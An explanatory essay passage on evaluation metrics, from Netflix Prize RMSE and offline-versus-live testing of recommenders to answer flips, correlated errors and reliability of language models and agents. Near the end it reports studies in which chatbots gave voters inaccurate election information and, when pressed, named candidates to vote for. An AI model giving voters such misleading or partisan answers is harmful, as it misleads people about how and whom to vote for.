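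A system that uses information about the occasion of a rating, such as its date, could legitimately beat an estimated noise barrier calculated without that information. Koren's baseline, for example, gave each customer a separate offset for each day, so it could predict some of the variation that a re-rating study would count as noise. Said and Bellogín consider any improvement below the barrier meaningless because the system may just be fitting noise, but that goes too far for systems like Koren's.

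Another approach is to reduce the noise. In *Rate It Again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked people to rate items again, used the answers to clean the data, and reported very significant gains in accuracy. A later review, *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems*, criticizes research on this noise for focusing mainly on accuracy, which doesn't measure how personal the recommendations are.

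### Can inconsistent ratings change the winner?

Jasberg and Sizov treated each rating as a random draw from a bell curve centered on the person's average and asked how often a ranking would change if everyone rated again. Their papers seem to disagree about the Netflix Prize.

*Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) calculates that an RMSE on 2.8 million ratings would typically vary by 0.0006. (The paper calls this figure the variance, but its results only work if it is the standard deviation.) The estimate hardly depends on how inconsistent customers are assumed to be, because the variation averages out over so many ratings. The paper puts the chance that the first and third places were in the wrong order at 4%. For third and fourth place it was 24%, and for pairs among places nine to twelve it was between 41% and 50%. The order could be wrong even though the scores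 vary very little, because the top three were only 0.0015 apart and the teams around tenth place were closer still.

Most of those probabilities are too high because the calculation assumes that the two systems' scores vary independently. If a customer changes a rating from four stars to three, the errors of both systems change. Suppose the third-placed entry's predictions differed from the winner's by 0.09 stars, as The Ensemble's did. The standard error of the gap would then be about 0.00008, and a gap of 0.0015 is almost twenty times that. The order around tenth place could still partly reflect chance, since those scores were within about 0.0002 of each other.

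*Assessment of Prediction Techniques* makes the much stronger claim that two systems must differ by about 20% in RMSE for anyone to reliably tell which is better. By that standard, even the improvement that won the million-dollar Netflix Prize was too small. But the 20% comes from simulations based on the 67 people and five trailers, which give only 335 person-trailer pairs. With 335 ratings, the standard error of an RMSE is about 4% of its value, compared with 0.06% on Netflix's test set. If the required gap shrinks in the same proportion, it falls from 20% to 0.3% for Netflix's test set.

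Jasberg and Sizov did apply the larger figure to Netflix, with the caveat "if our findings may apply". They concluded that either the winner might be indistinguishable from Cinematch or many other entries might be indistinguishable from the winner. Their third paper, *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), helps to show why the figure doesn't apply to Netflix. It found that about 2,500 ratings were enough to rank two good systems 10% apart with less than a 5% chance of error. A gap one-tenth as large needs a hundred times as many ratings, or 250,000, and Netflix's test set had more than five times that number.

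By one estimate, people would have to rate the same item about 1,000 times to measure precisely how much an RMSE varies. That makes it hard to locate the magic barrier, the lowest RMSE that noise in the ratings allows, but it doesn't stop anyone from comparing how well two systems predict the same ratings.

A statistically reliable gap may still make no difference to a user. For example, learning that Joe is a harsh critic brings a system closer to the lowest possible error but doesn't change the films it recommends to him. Conversely, the two finalists' RMSEs were too close to separate, but their predictions typically differed by 0.09 stars, enough to change two or three of a customer's top ten films in the earlier bell-curve illustration.

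## Do users notice when prediction error falls?

There is little direct evidence that users notice a small fall in prediction error. A direct test would give people recommenders that differ only slightly in RMSE, but Netflix and academic researchers have mostly compared systems that differ in several ways at once. Their results show that people respond to personalised recommendations, but that offline scores don't reliably predict which of two good systems people will prefer.

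### What Netflix did with the contest's methods

Netflix put two of the contest's methods into service, but not the winning entry. Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explain in *Netflix Recommendations* that both came from the team that won the first Progress Prize, which had spent more than 2,000 hours on its entry. One was a form of SVD with an RMSE of 0.8914, and the other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple kind of neural network, with an RMSE of 0.8990. Blending the two gave an RMSE of 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch and roughly three-quarters of the improvement that the Grand Prize required. Netflix's engineers had to adapt the methods because the company had more than 5 billion ratings, fifty times as many as in the contest, and members kept adding new ones.

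The Grand Prize entry blended hundreds of models and lowered RMSE by about a further 2.6%. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods offline and decided that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* (2012) concluded that the winning solution "just wasn't that useful". But Amatriain and Basilico don't mention any trial of it on customers. Netflix weighed a gain on stored data against the engineering effort, which doesn't show whether customers would have noticed the gain. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, nevertheless thought the company had got much more than its money's worth from the contest, according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009).

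Average error can also fall without improving the predictions people most need. Before the contest ended, the New York Times interviewed a contestant, Len Bertoni, who could usually predict ratings of ordinary hits to within 0.8 stars but missed by an average of 1.2 on *Napoleon Dynamite*, an odd comedy that divided its audience. When Netflix released the winning predictions, Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, found that their RMSE for *Napoleon Dynamite* was 1.19, the highest for any film with more than 50,000 ratings, so the winning entry would have given little help to a customer deciding whether to rent it.

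By then, Netflix's task was changing. DVD customers chose films days or weeks ahead, and chose carefully because exchanging a disc took more than a day. Streaming customers want something to watch immediately. They can try several titles in one evening, and Netflix can see which ones they finish.

Predicted ratings became one ingredient among many. Amatriain, in *Big & Personal*, describes a basic ranking score that combines a video's popularity, $p$, with the user's predicted rating, $r$:

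$$\text{score}(u,v) = w_1\,p(v) + w_2\,r(u,v) + b$$

Here $u$ is the user, $v$ is the video, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ come from training on past choices. The constant $b$ doesn't affect the order. Suppose both weights are 1 and popularity runs from 0 to 1. An obscure film with a predicted rating of 4.8 and a popularity of 0.1 scores 4.9, while a hit with a predicted rating of 4.3 and a popularity of 0.9 scores 5.2 and ranks higher. Correcting the obscure film's predicted rating by a tenth of a star would not change the order. Netflix's actual system added many other kinds of information, some of which improved the ranking far more than others.

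In 2017, Netflix replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or down and its predicted rating with a "% Match" score. Netflix explained in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that more than a year of testing had shown that many members misunderstood the stars. Shopping sites average stars for other customers to read, whereas Netflix used them to learn the member's own taste. In a test, members who got thumbs rated three times as much. That is good evidence that thumbs get more feedback, but Netflix gave no figures on whether they led to better recommendations.

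### How Netflix decides whether a change helped

Netflix judges new algorithms by A/B tests that usually run for two to six months, according to *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at the company. The tests measure whether members use the changed part of the product more, watch more Netflix overall, and stay subscribed at a higher rate. Many changes improve only the first measure. For example, a better row of similar titles may just take viewing away from other rows.

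Gomez-Uribe and Hunt don't trust anyone's impression of a list of recommendations, including their own. Netflix compared two sets of titles to recommend to people who had watched *House of Cards*. Most people think one set looks more relevant, partly because it includes the original British series, but the other, which leans towards popular titles, did better in an A/B test. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also show the top nine titles that two versions of an algorithm chose for one of them. Even he couldn't tell which list was better for him. So a user may benefit from a better list without noticing the improvement.

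A short list matters on Netflix because a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. But a better list has to be much better to affect how many people cancel. If a share $p$ of members stay subscribed, the standard error of the difference between two groups of $n$ members is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If half the members stay and each group has 2 million members, the standard error of the difference in retention is 0.05 percentage points. Netflix could only just detect a difference of 0.1 points, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that even a change that small requires a very meaningful improvement. By comparison, the 1% gap in RMSE between the invented systems A and B would be detectable with about 1,600 shared ratings. A gain in accuracy can therefore be clear on stored data but undetectable in a retention test with 4 million people. If the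 test detects no difference, users may get no benefit from the change, or a small one.

That is partly why Netflix also looks at viewing time, which rises and falls with retention but is more sensitive. When retention appears to improve but viewing does not increase, Netflix repeats the test and usually finds no improvement.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimate that personalisation and recommendations together save Netflix more than $1 billion a year, mainly by reducing cancellations. This figure covers everything from the choice of rows to the order of titles within them, so we can't use it to work out what a 1% cut in RMSE is worth.

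### Asking people about their recommendations

User studies can detect effects that are too small or too slow to change subscriptions. The most relevant one, *Looking for "Good" Recommendations* (Cremonesi, Garzotto and colleagues, 2011), uses several methods from the Netflix experiments described earlier. It tested seven recommenders on 210 people, 30 for each. Participants rated five films they knew, received five recommendations and answered questions about them. If they had not seen a recommended film, they could watch the trailer before rating how much it interested them.

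The researchers also calculated each method's hit rate for a top-five list, using Netflix ratings and 1,000 random rivals for each favourite:

| Method | Hit rate | Perceived accuracy | Novelty | Overall satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureSVD, 50 numbers per film | 29% | middle | low | high |
| PureSVD, 300 numbers per film | 25% | middle | middle | middle |
| Asymmetric SVD | 13% | middle | high | low |
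| Summed neighbourhood | 12% | low | middle | low |
| Most popular | 11% | high | low | high |
| Correlation neighbourhood | 8% | low | high | low |
| Similar descriptions | 1% | low | high | middle |

(For satisfaction, the table follows the paper's own ranking, though its text names the larger PureSVD instead of the smaller one as a favourite.)

The popularity list gave everyone the same five films, including *Forrest Gump* and two parts of *The Lord of the Rings*. It had one of the lower hit rates, yet people thought its recommendations were the most accurate and were among the most satisfied. Most had already seen the films, so when asked about accuracy, they were often judging whether they had liked them. A high accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that the list helped them choose what to watch next.

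Two of the methods predict star ratings, so their RMSEs can be compared. On the original Netflix data, asymmetric SVD had an RMSE 4% lower than the correlation neighbourhood method. Participants also found its recommendations somewhat more accurate. In the offline test, asymmetric SVD was the best method at avoiding bad films. It put a film that the user had given one star in the top five only 0.1% of the time, against 2.5% for the popularity list. Even so, both asymmetric SVD and the correlation neighbourhood method were in the lowest group for overall satisfaction.

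Cremonesi and colleagues concluded that offline accuracy is not necessarily a good guide to perceived quality. Their study is too weak to support much more than that. It had 30 people per method, so if scores on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, it could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a point or more. Each method also had its own pair of student interviewers, who recruited friends, relatives and schoolmates as participants, so a friendlier group could have raised a method's score. The participants had rated only five films, while users in the Netflix data had rated 154 on average. A method that needs a long history to learn someone's taste could therefore do well offline and badly in the interviews.

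Cremonesi and colleagues describe an older experiment by Shearer (2001), in which 29 people received film recommendations, some personalised and some based on simple averages, and then watched the films. They were slightly more confident in the personalised recommendations but thought the quality of both kinds was almost the same.

People who can compare recommenders over a longer period seem to prefer personalised ones. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015), Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues let MovieLens users switch between several algorithms. A quarter of them did, mostly trying a few and then settling on one. The largest number chose matrix factorisation, the family of methods that includes SVD, and slightly fewer chose a neighbourhood method. Both were far more popular than sorting films by average rating. The algorithms produced measurably different lists, but those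 differences did not directly predict which one a user would choose. These users volunteered to experiment, so they may have been more attentive than most, but their choices suggest that people notice when recommendations aren't personalised and have weaker or more varied preferences between two personalised recommenders.

### Do offline tests predict live results?

Several direct comparisons have found that offline and live tests rank recommenders differently. Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) report in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* that recommending the most popular stories on the Swiss news site was the best strategy offline and the worst one live. One possible reason is that readers find the biggest stories on the front page on their own, so a recommender can score well on stored clicks by suggesting articles that people would have read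 anyway. Recommenders that adapted to readers during their visit raised the share of recommendations that people clicked by up to 35%, and visits became two and a half times as long.

In the film study by Cremonesi and colleagues, by contrast, popular films did poorly offline and well with people. Simply marking down popular items therefore cannot correct offline results.

Offline and live tests can also disagree because they involve different people. Stella, Rossetti and Zanker (2016) ruled out that explanation in *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms* by running both tests on the same participants, and the offline ranking still clearly contradicted the live one. *A comparative analysis of offline and online evaluations* also found frequent contradictions between the two kinds of test for research-paper recommendations.

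Jeunen (2019), in *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems*, traces much of the problem to how researchers use stored data. Many tests hide a randomly chosen item from each user's history and train on the rest, so a system can learn from what people did in June to predict what they did in May, which no live system can do. The data also come from a service that was already recommending items. Users couldn't click on titles they never saw, so a new system gets no credit for recommending them.

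Netflix's offline tests have the same flaw, even though they keep events in order. The company might train 100 versions of an algorithm on data up to two days ago, then check how highly each ranked the videos that members have played since. This assumes that members would have played the same videos whatever Netflix had recommended. So an algorithm tends to score badly if its recommendations differ a lot from the current one's. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt rely on these tests to choose what to A/B test, but find them less predictive of the A/B results than they would like.

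A partial solution is to let the live system choose at random among good options and record the chances. Each result then gets a weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(i \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the chance that the new system would recommend item $i$ in situation $x$, and the denominator is the chance that the old system did. If the old system recommended a song 10% of the time and the new one would recommend it 30% of the time, each recorded play of that song counts three times. This resembles the correction for missing ratings described earlier, except that the service knows the chances because it set them. Jeunen cites work on music playlists in which offline results weighted this way correlated with a series of A/B tests, but that work dealt with what Jeunen calls an idealised environment. The method also fails if the old system never recommends the items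 that the new one prefers.

In *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, Maksai, Garcin and Faltings predicted live performance by combining offline accuracy with how diverse the recommendations are, how much of the catalogue they cover and how pleasantly surprising they are. They proposed tuning recommenders with this combination instead of running a new live test each time.

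The newest evidence suggests that large differences between recommenders matter to users, but that offline tests are still poor at separating closer competitors. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026) estimates what would happen if Netflix replaced its current system with a simpler one. Viewing would fall by 12% with recommendations based on popularity, but by only 4% with matrix factorisation. If those estimates are right, matrix factorisation, which did so well in the Netflix Prize, provides about two-thirds of the current system's gain over popularity. The estimates come from a model of viewers' choices, which the researchers checked against a randomised experiment, rather than from switching members to the simpler systems. They measure viewing, not satisfaction or RMSE.

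The 12% is much smaller than the headline figures for recommendations. Netflix's recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours that members streamed in 2015, according to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt. But without it, members would still have found something to watch, often the same thing.

The best recent evidence on more closely matched systems is the MovieLens comparison by Parajuli and colleagues. Standard offline tests were only somewhat better than guessing at matching users' judgments of their top tens. The study was small and included no A/B test, but a developer who chooses between two similar systems on offline results alone is likely to be wrong quite often.

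### Accurate but not useful

McNee, Riedl and Konstan argued in 2006 that accuracy is not enough to make a recommender useful. Their example was a travel recommender that suggests only places you have already visited. It could rank them in exactly your order of preference and still be useless. Offline tests encourage this problem because they can check a system only on items that the user has already found.

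Their other main objection was that accuracy measures score each recommendation separately. If you loved one *Star Trek* film, a recommender could fill your top ten with the others. Each might be a good prediction, but the tenth adds very little to the first nine, and the list is no help when you want a comedy. They wanted researchers to judge the list as a whole, including its variety and whether it contains anything the user didn't know about.

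Netflix came to share some of this view. A household often shares one account, so its top ten had to include something for each family member. Amatriain and Basilico write that many parts of the system aimed for diversity as well as accuracy.

The 2012 workshop "Beyond RMSE" tried to turn such criticism into better methods. Amatriain and colleagues wanted to find out which offline measures best predict live success, and how to measure qualities such as novelty, diversity and risk. Participants objected to RMSE partly because of their own experience with offline and live tests, but they did not agree on a replacement. They thought the right measure depends on the purpose, and that novelty, for example, matters more to someone exploring than to someone looking for a particular kind of item. Most also felt that academics should keep using general measures and leave business-specific ones to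 companies.

Accuracy still arguably comes before variety and novelty. Both are easy to increase by recommending things people won't like, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt point out that random recommendations might spread viewing across the catalogue more evenly than personalised ones. In the study of seven film recommenders, none of the three methods with the most novel recommendations was among the most satisfying. Cremonesi and colleagues thought that satisfaction depended more on perceived accuracy than on novelty.

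This supports accuracy in the everyday sense of recommending things that suit the user. It gives weaker support to RMSE, which can improve because a system has learned how harshly Joe rates films. The travel recommender shows that suiting the user's taste is not enough either.

### Viewing time is a proxy too

A/B tests measure what people do, but someone still has to decide which behaviour counts as success. Netflix's choice followed from its reliance on revenue from subscriptions that members could easily cancel. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt therefore consider maximising revenue "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value that members get. This is a reasonable rough guide, but people also keep subscriptions out of habit, or for one series that a child watches.

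Viewing time can also mislead. A member who discovers a long television series may watch 60 hours of it, while one who discovers a wonderful film watches two. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that counting hours gives far too much credit to long series, and that counting different titles may overcorrect in favour of films. They also considered how quickly members start watching something, but could not tell whether faster or slower was better, because a quick start could mean that the recommendations were good, while a slower one could mean that a member had read a clear description, rejected a poor choice and found a better one.

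People can also choose differently in the moment than they would in advance. Techdirt suggested that people renting DVDs ordered serious films because they optimistically expected to be in the mood for them by the time they arrived. One reader of the article, who used a British rental service, kept ordering the same film and sending it back unwatched, while streaming "a lot of trash". A recommender trained on what this reader watched would offer more trash, while one trained on the rental queue would keep recommending the unwatched film. Neither record shows which the reader would be happier to have watched.

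Star ratings are noisy, and people leave most films unrated, but the ratings at least record people's opinions, usually after they have seen the film. A viewer can give two stars to a film that kept them watching until midnight, even though it would count as a success if measured by viewing time.

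## What can two AI models with nearly equal scores do differently?

Suppose two AI models take the same test of 100 questions, and one gets 80 right while the other gets 81. They may differ on a single question, if the second model gets everything right that the first does and one more. They may also differ on 39 questions, if no question defeats them both. The first model gets 20 wrong and the second 19, so if $w$ is the number that both get wrong, exactly one of them is right on

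$$(20 - w) + (19 - w) = 39 - 2w$$

questions.

| Both wrong, $w$ | Only the first model right | Only the second model right | Questions on which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 3.8 (independent errors) | 15.2 | 16.2 | about 31 |
| 0 | 19 | 20 | 39 |

If the errors are independent, the second model fails on 19% of the questions that the first gets wrong, just as it does on the rest. Both models then fail on 3.8 questions on average, and exactly one fails on about 31.

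The invented recommenders A and B also had nearly equal scores and many changed cases, again because their errors were not perfectly correlated. But the two comparisons differ in three ways. Raising one film's score can push another out of the top ten, whereas answering one question correctly doesn't push out the answer to another. Two different lists of films may be equally good, but each difference on a benchmark is a gain or a loss for whoever needed that answer. Finally, RMSE doesn't measure the quality of the list, while the score of 81 does mean that the second model got more of these questions right.

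Whether it would also do better on new questions depends on how often the models differ. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two systems on the same cases, ignores every question that both get right or both get wrong. If only the first model is right on $b$ questions and only the second on $c$, the second model's lead in standard errors is roughly

$$\frac{c - b}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

On a test of 10,000 questions, a one-point lead is 100 questions. If one model is right and the other wrong on 3,140 questions, as expected if their errors are independent, the lead is 1.8 standard errors and could be luck. If that happens on only 300 questions, the lead is 5.8 standard errors and is almost certainly not luck. Both models' scores are the same in either case, so you need item-level results, which record how each model did on each question, to tell the cases apart.

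### Answers that flip while the score holds still

Machine-learning researchers had several names for this problem before chatbots became popular. Predictive churn is the change in individual predictions when a developer updates a model. Some predictions can go from right to wrong even if overall accuracy improves. Predictive multiplicity means that several models fit the data about equally well but make conflicting predictions about the same people, which matters if the prediction decides who gets a loan. Underspecification means that the training data and the usual test don't determine which of many equally good models a developer gets, and those models may behave differently in use. The recommenders that ranked items differently after retraining from another random starting point are an example.

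A compressed language model can score almost the same as the original and still answer many questions differently. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for instance by quantization, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely. They usually then check that its benchmark scores have held up. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) also measured "flips", the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested six versions of quantization on seven tasks, mostly with the Llama 2 and Yi families of chat models. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, but with five of the six versions many answers flipped, up to 13.6% of them.

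The gains and losses nearly cancel because a model's wrong answers change more easily than its correct ones. On a question with four options, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer that changes at random has only one chance in three of becoming right. A model gives each option a probability and picks the highest. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest Llama 2 model's first choice led its second by an average of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance can reverse a narrow lead, much as it can swap the tenth and eleventh films on a list where the scores are close. One 4-bit version of this model changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

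Suppose the original model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, compression changes about 33 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues found that somewhat more than a third of changed wrong answers typically become right. If the share is half, the model gains 23 correct answers and loses 33, so its score drops by one percentage point even though 56 answers flip. The other 23 changes are from one wrong answer to another, which the flip rate doesn't count.

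Flips were rarer on easy tasks and in larger models. They affected 2–4% of answers to trivia questions, but 12–30% of answers to multi-step school mathematics problems. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, can also stay the same when a model's predictions change. It depends on the average log-probability the model gave to the actual words, so increases for some words can cancel out decreases for others.

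Flips aren't always bad. A new model that corrected a tenth of the old one's mistakes would also have many of them. Counting flips suits compression because a compressed model is supposed to behave like the original while costing less to run. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if people use the model for tasks much like the test. But when they had the models hold 80 short conversations, judged by GPT-4, those with many flips did significantly worse than the originals, a drop in quality that wasn't visible in their accuracy scores.

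Newer work has made flips easier to predict. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measures how often compression changes the most likely next token (a word or part of one) and compares that rate with the total variation between the original and compressed models' probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if the original gives two possible tokens 60% and 40% and the compressed model gives them 55% and 45%, the total variation is five percentage points, although the most likely token stays the same. Over many tokens, the share that changed was close to the average total variation, so with an average of five points, about 5% of choices would change, though in theory several times as many could.

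A model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has altered it. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on small models that make decisions, cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who measured how many answers changed when they restarted the system, switched the software that runs it or processed requests in different batches. They attributed only the changes beyond that baseline to compression. Any comparison of two models needs a similar baseline to separate these changes from differences between the models.

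### Different models often make the same mistakes

Several studies have found that models from different companies make similar mistakes. These models have a good deal in common, including much of the public text they learn from. They may still disagree with each other more than a model does with its compressed copy, but their similarity limits how much a user can gain or lose by switching.

Two models' mistakes can be alike in two ways. The models may tend to fail on the same questions, which raises $w$ and brings the number of questions that only one gets right below the 31 expected from independent errors. They may also give the same wrong answer when both fail. This doesn't change how often only one is right, but it means the user sees the same mistake from both.

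*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to individual questions on two public leaderboards. Two closely related Llama models did so on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on nearly all of those, even though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors.

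In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers also had 15 models vote on each answer. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. The actual vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

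Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model got 9.5% wrong, and on about five-sixths of those, at least one other model had the right answer. Part of that may be lucky guessing, since 15 models have 15 chances at each question, but it still shows that models with similar mistakes aren't interchangeable. Users have trouble knowing which model to believe, because the one with the right answer is often outvoted.

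*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two kinds of similarity by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the models that scored 80 and 81 both fail on ten questions and give the same wrong answer to eight of them. At least one model is wrong on 29 questions, so the measure is 8/29, or 28%. If their errors were independent and each chose randomly among three wrong options, it would be under 4%.

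Some of that similarity may come from the questions, because any model might choose a tempting wrong option. The researchers therefore used the remaining models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match anyway. They also sampled five answers from each model and compared all 25 pairings, so that the result didn't depend on one unlucky answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

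Confidence doesn't reliably expose the shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, and all four got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample was too small to show that they chose the same wrong answer more often than by chance, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. But together with the larger studies, this study suggests that asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than asking an independent expert.

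### Who gets the wrong answers

Even if two models make the same number of mistakes, they may make them at different people's expense. Here is an invented test in which 900 questions come from English speakers and 100 from Spanish speakers:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| English questions answered correctly | 720 of 900 (80%) | 747 of 900 (83%) |
| Spanish questions answered correctly | 80 of 100 (80%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
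| All questions | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) |

The new model has the higher score, but Spanish speakers now get 37 wrong answers instead of 20. If a minority makes up a share $m$ of the test, the average rises whenever

$$(1-m) \times \text{majority's gain} > m \times \text{minority's loss}$$

If 10% of the test questions are in Spanish, a gain of one percentage point on the other questions raises the average score as long as the loss on the Spanish questions is less than nine points. If the test had no Spanish questions, the average would not reflect a loss of any size.

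Reporting the score for each group is the obvious remedy, but each group needs enough questions. If each model answers a separate sample of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between scores of 80% and 63% is about six points. Chance could therefore easily produce a fall of five points, but probably not one of 17. Testing both models on the same Spanish questions would usually give a more precise estimate of the difference.

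On the eve of the 2026 US midterms, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR, the American public radio network, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The report's figures come from a study commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder had summarised it a week earlier. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date.

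That figure pools seven services. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each service gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. A voter who knew only the pooled rate would have greatly underestimated the risk of asking Claude and overestimated the risk of asking most of the others.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of the model's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used an interface meant for developers. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports the nonprofit's reply that it had compared Claude's answers from that interface with those on the website and found them similar. The objection is reasonable in principle, since a model's score depends on its instructions and tools. But if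 the nonprofit's comparison is sound, the objection doesn't account for a rate of one in three.

The study also separated errors by severity. It found that 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. So more than half of the wrong or outdated answers were less serious. Someone choosing a chatbot would want a count of serious errors for each service, because a chatbot that often gets minor details wrong could be safer than one that rarely makes mistakes but gives the wrong date when it does.

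The researchers also asked some questions in both English and Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32% of the responses about voting were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% in English. A measure that only checks the facts in completed answers would leave out these failures, and might even give a service a higher score for not answering.

NPR's test shows how asking only once can hide a difference between chatbots. Reporters asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five declined. A test that stopped there would have scored them equally. After two or three more prompts, four of the five listed candidates for a voter with liberal views and for a voter with conservative views, while Gemini still declined. None did so for an independent voter. OpenAI said that most people don't use ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic found such requests in only about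 0.01% of a sample of US conversations with Claude. Those replies concern how common such requests are, but the chatbots still behaved differently when pressed.

A test can miss very rare failures entirely. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, removing that fault would raise its score by only a tenth of a point. A random sample of 100 questions has a 90% chance of including no such failure. It takes about 3,000 questions without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Developers who worry about a particular harm therefore need to test for it deliberately and report the result separately.

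### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, bring another difference that a single score can hide. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may complete a task today and fail at the same task tomorrow. Most benchmarks report the average success rate for one attempt. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it solves the task eight times out of eight is

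$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

Researchers call the chance of succeeding on all of $k$ attempts pass^k, and the chance of succeeding at least once pass@k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real attempts often deviate from the simple power formula because they are not fully independent. The formula also applies to one task at a time, and applying it to an average over many tasks can be badly wrong. Consider two invented agents with the same average:

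| | Erratic agent: 90% chance on every task | Predictable agent: always solves nine tasks in ten, never the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| All of eight attempts | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight attempts | almost 100% | 90% |

Which agent is more useful depends on the work. A programmer who can check each result and try again would prefer the erratic one, which can eventually solve every task. A company that lets an agent process refunds unsupervised would prefer the predictable one and give the remaining tenth of cases to its staff.

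Current models show both patterns. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with a 58.3% success rate, but second on the estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 attempts, with 46.9%. If its chance had been 58.3% on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000 tries. It must therefore have succeeded almost every time on nearly half the tasks and rarely on many of the others, much like the predictable agent.

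Other models were closer to the erratic one:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Estimated chance of 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Kimi K3 solved more of the tasks at least once than any other model, but it could rarely be relied on to solve the same task 20 times in a row. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row, at 47.5%. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to about three tasks out of 507, which is too small to call either model more reliable.

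The last column is also slightly too high. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 44 tasks, or 8.7% of the total, compared with the estimate of 11.8%. The estimate raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task solved 19 times out of 20 still contributes 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a success. On average this overstates the true chance of 20 successes in a row, because a lucky set of attempts raises the result by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

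There is an unbiased way to estimate the chance of at least one success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the usual formula for a task on which an agent has succeeded $C$ times in $N$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. For example, with three successes in ten attempts, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is 71%. A large gap between this figure and the success rate for one attempt means that the model can find solutions, but not consistently. According to the framework, pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model will achieve after training, though developers may hope that further training will close the gap.

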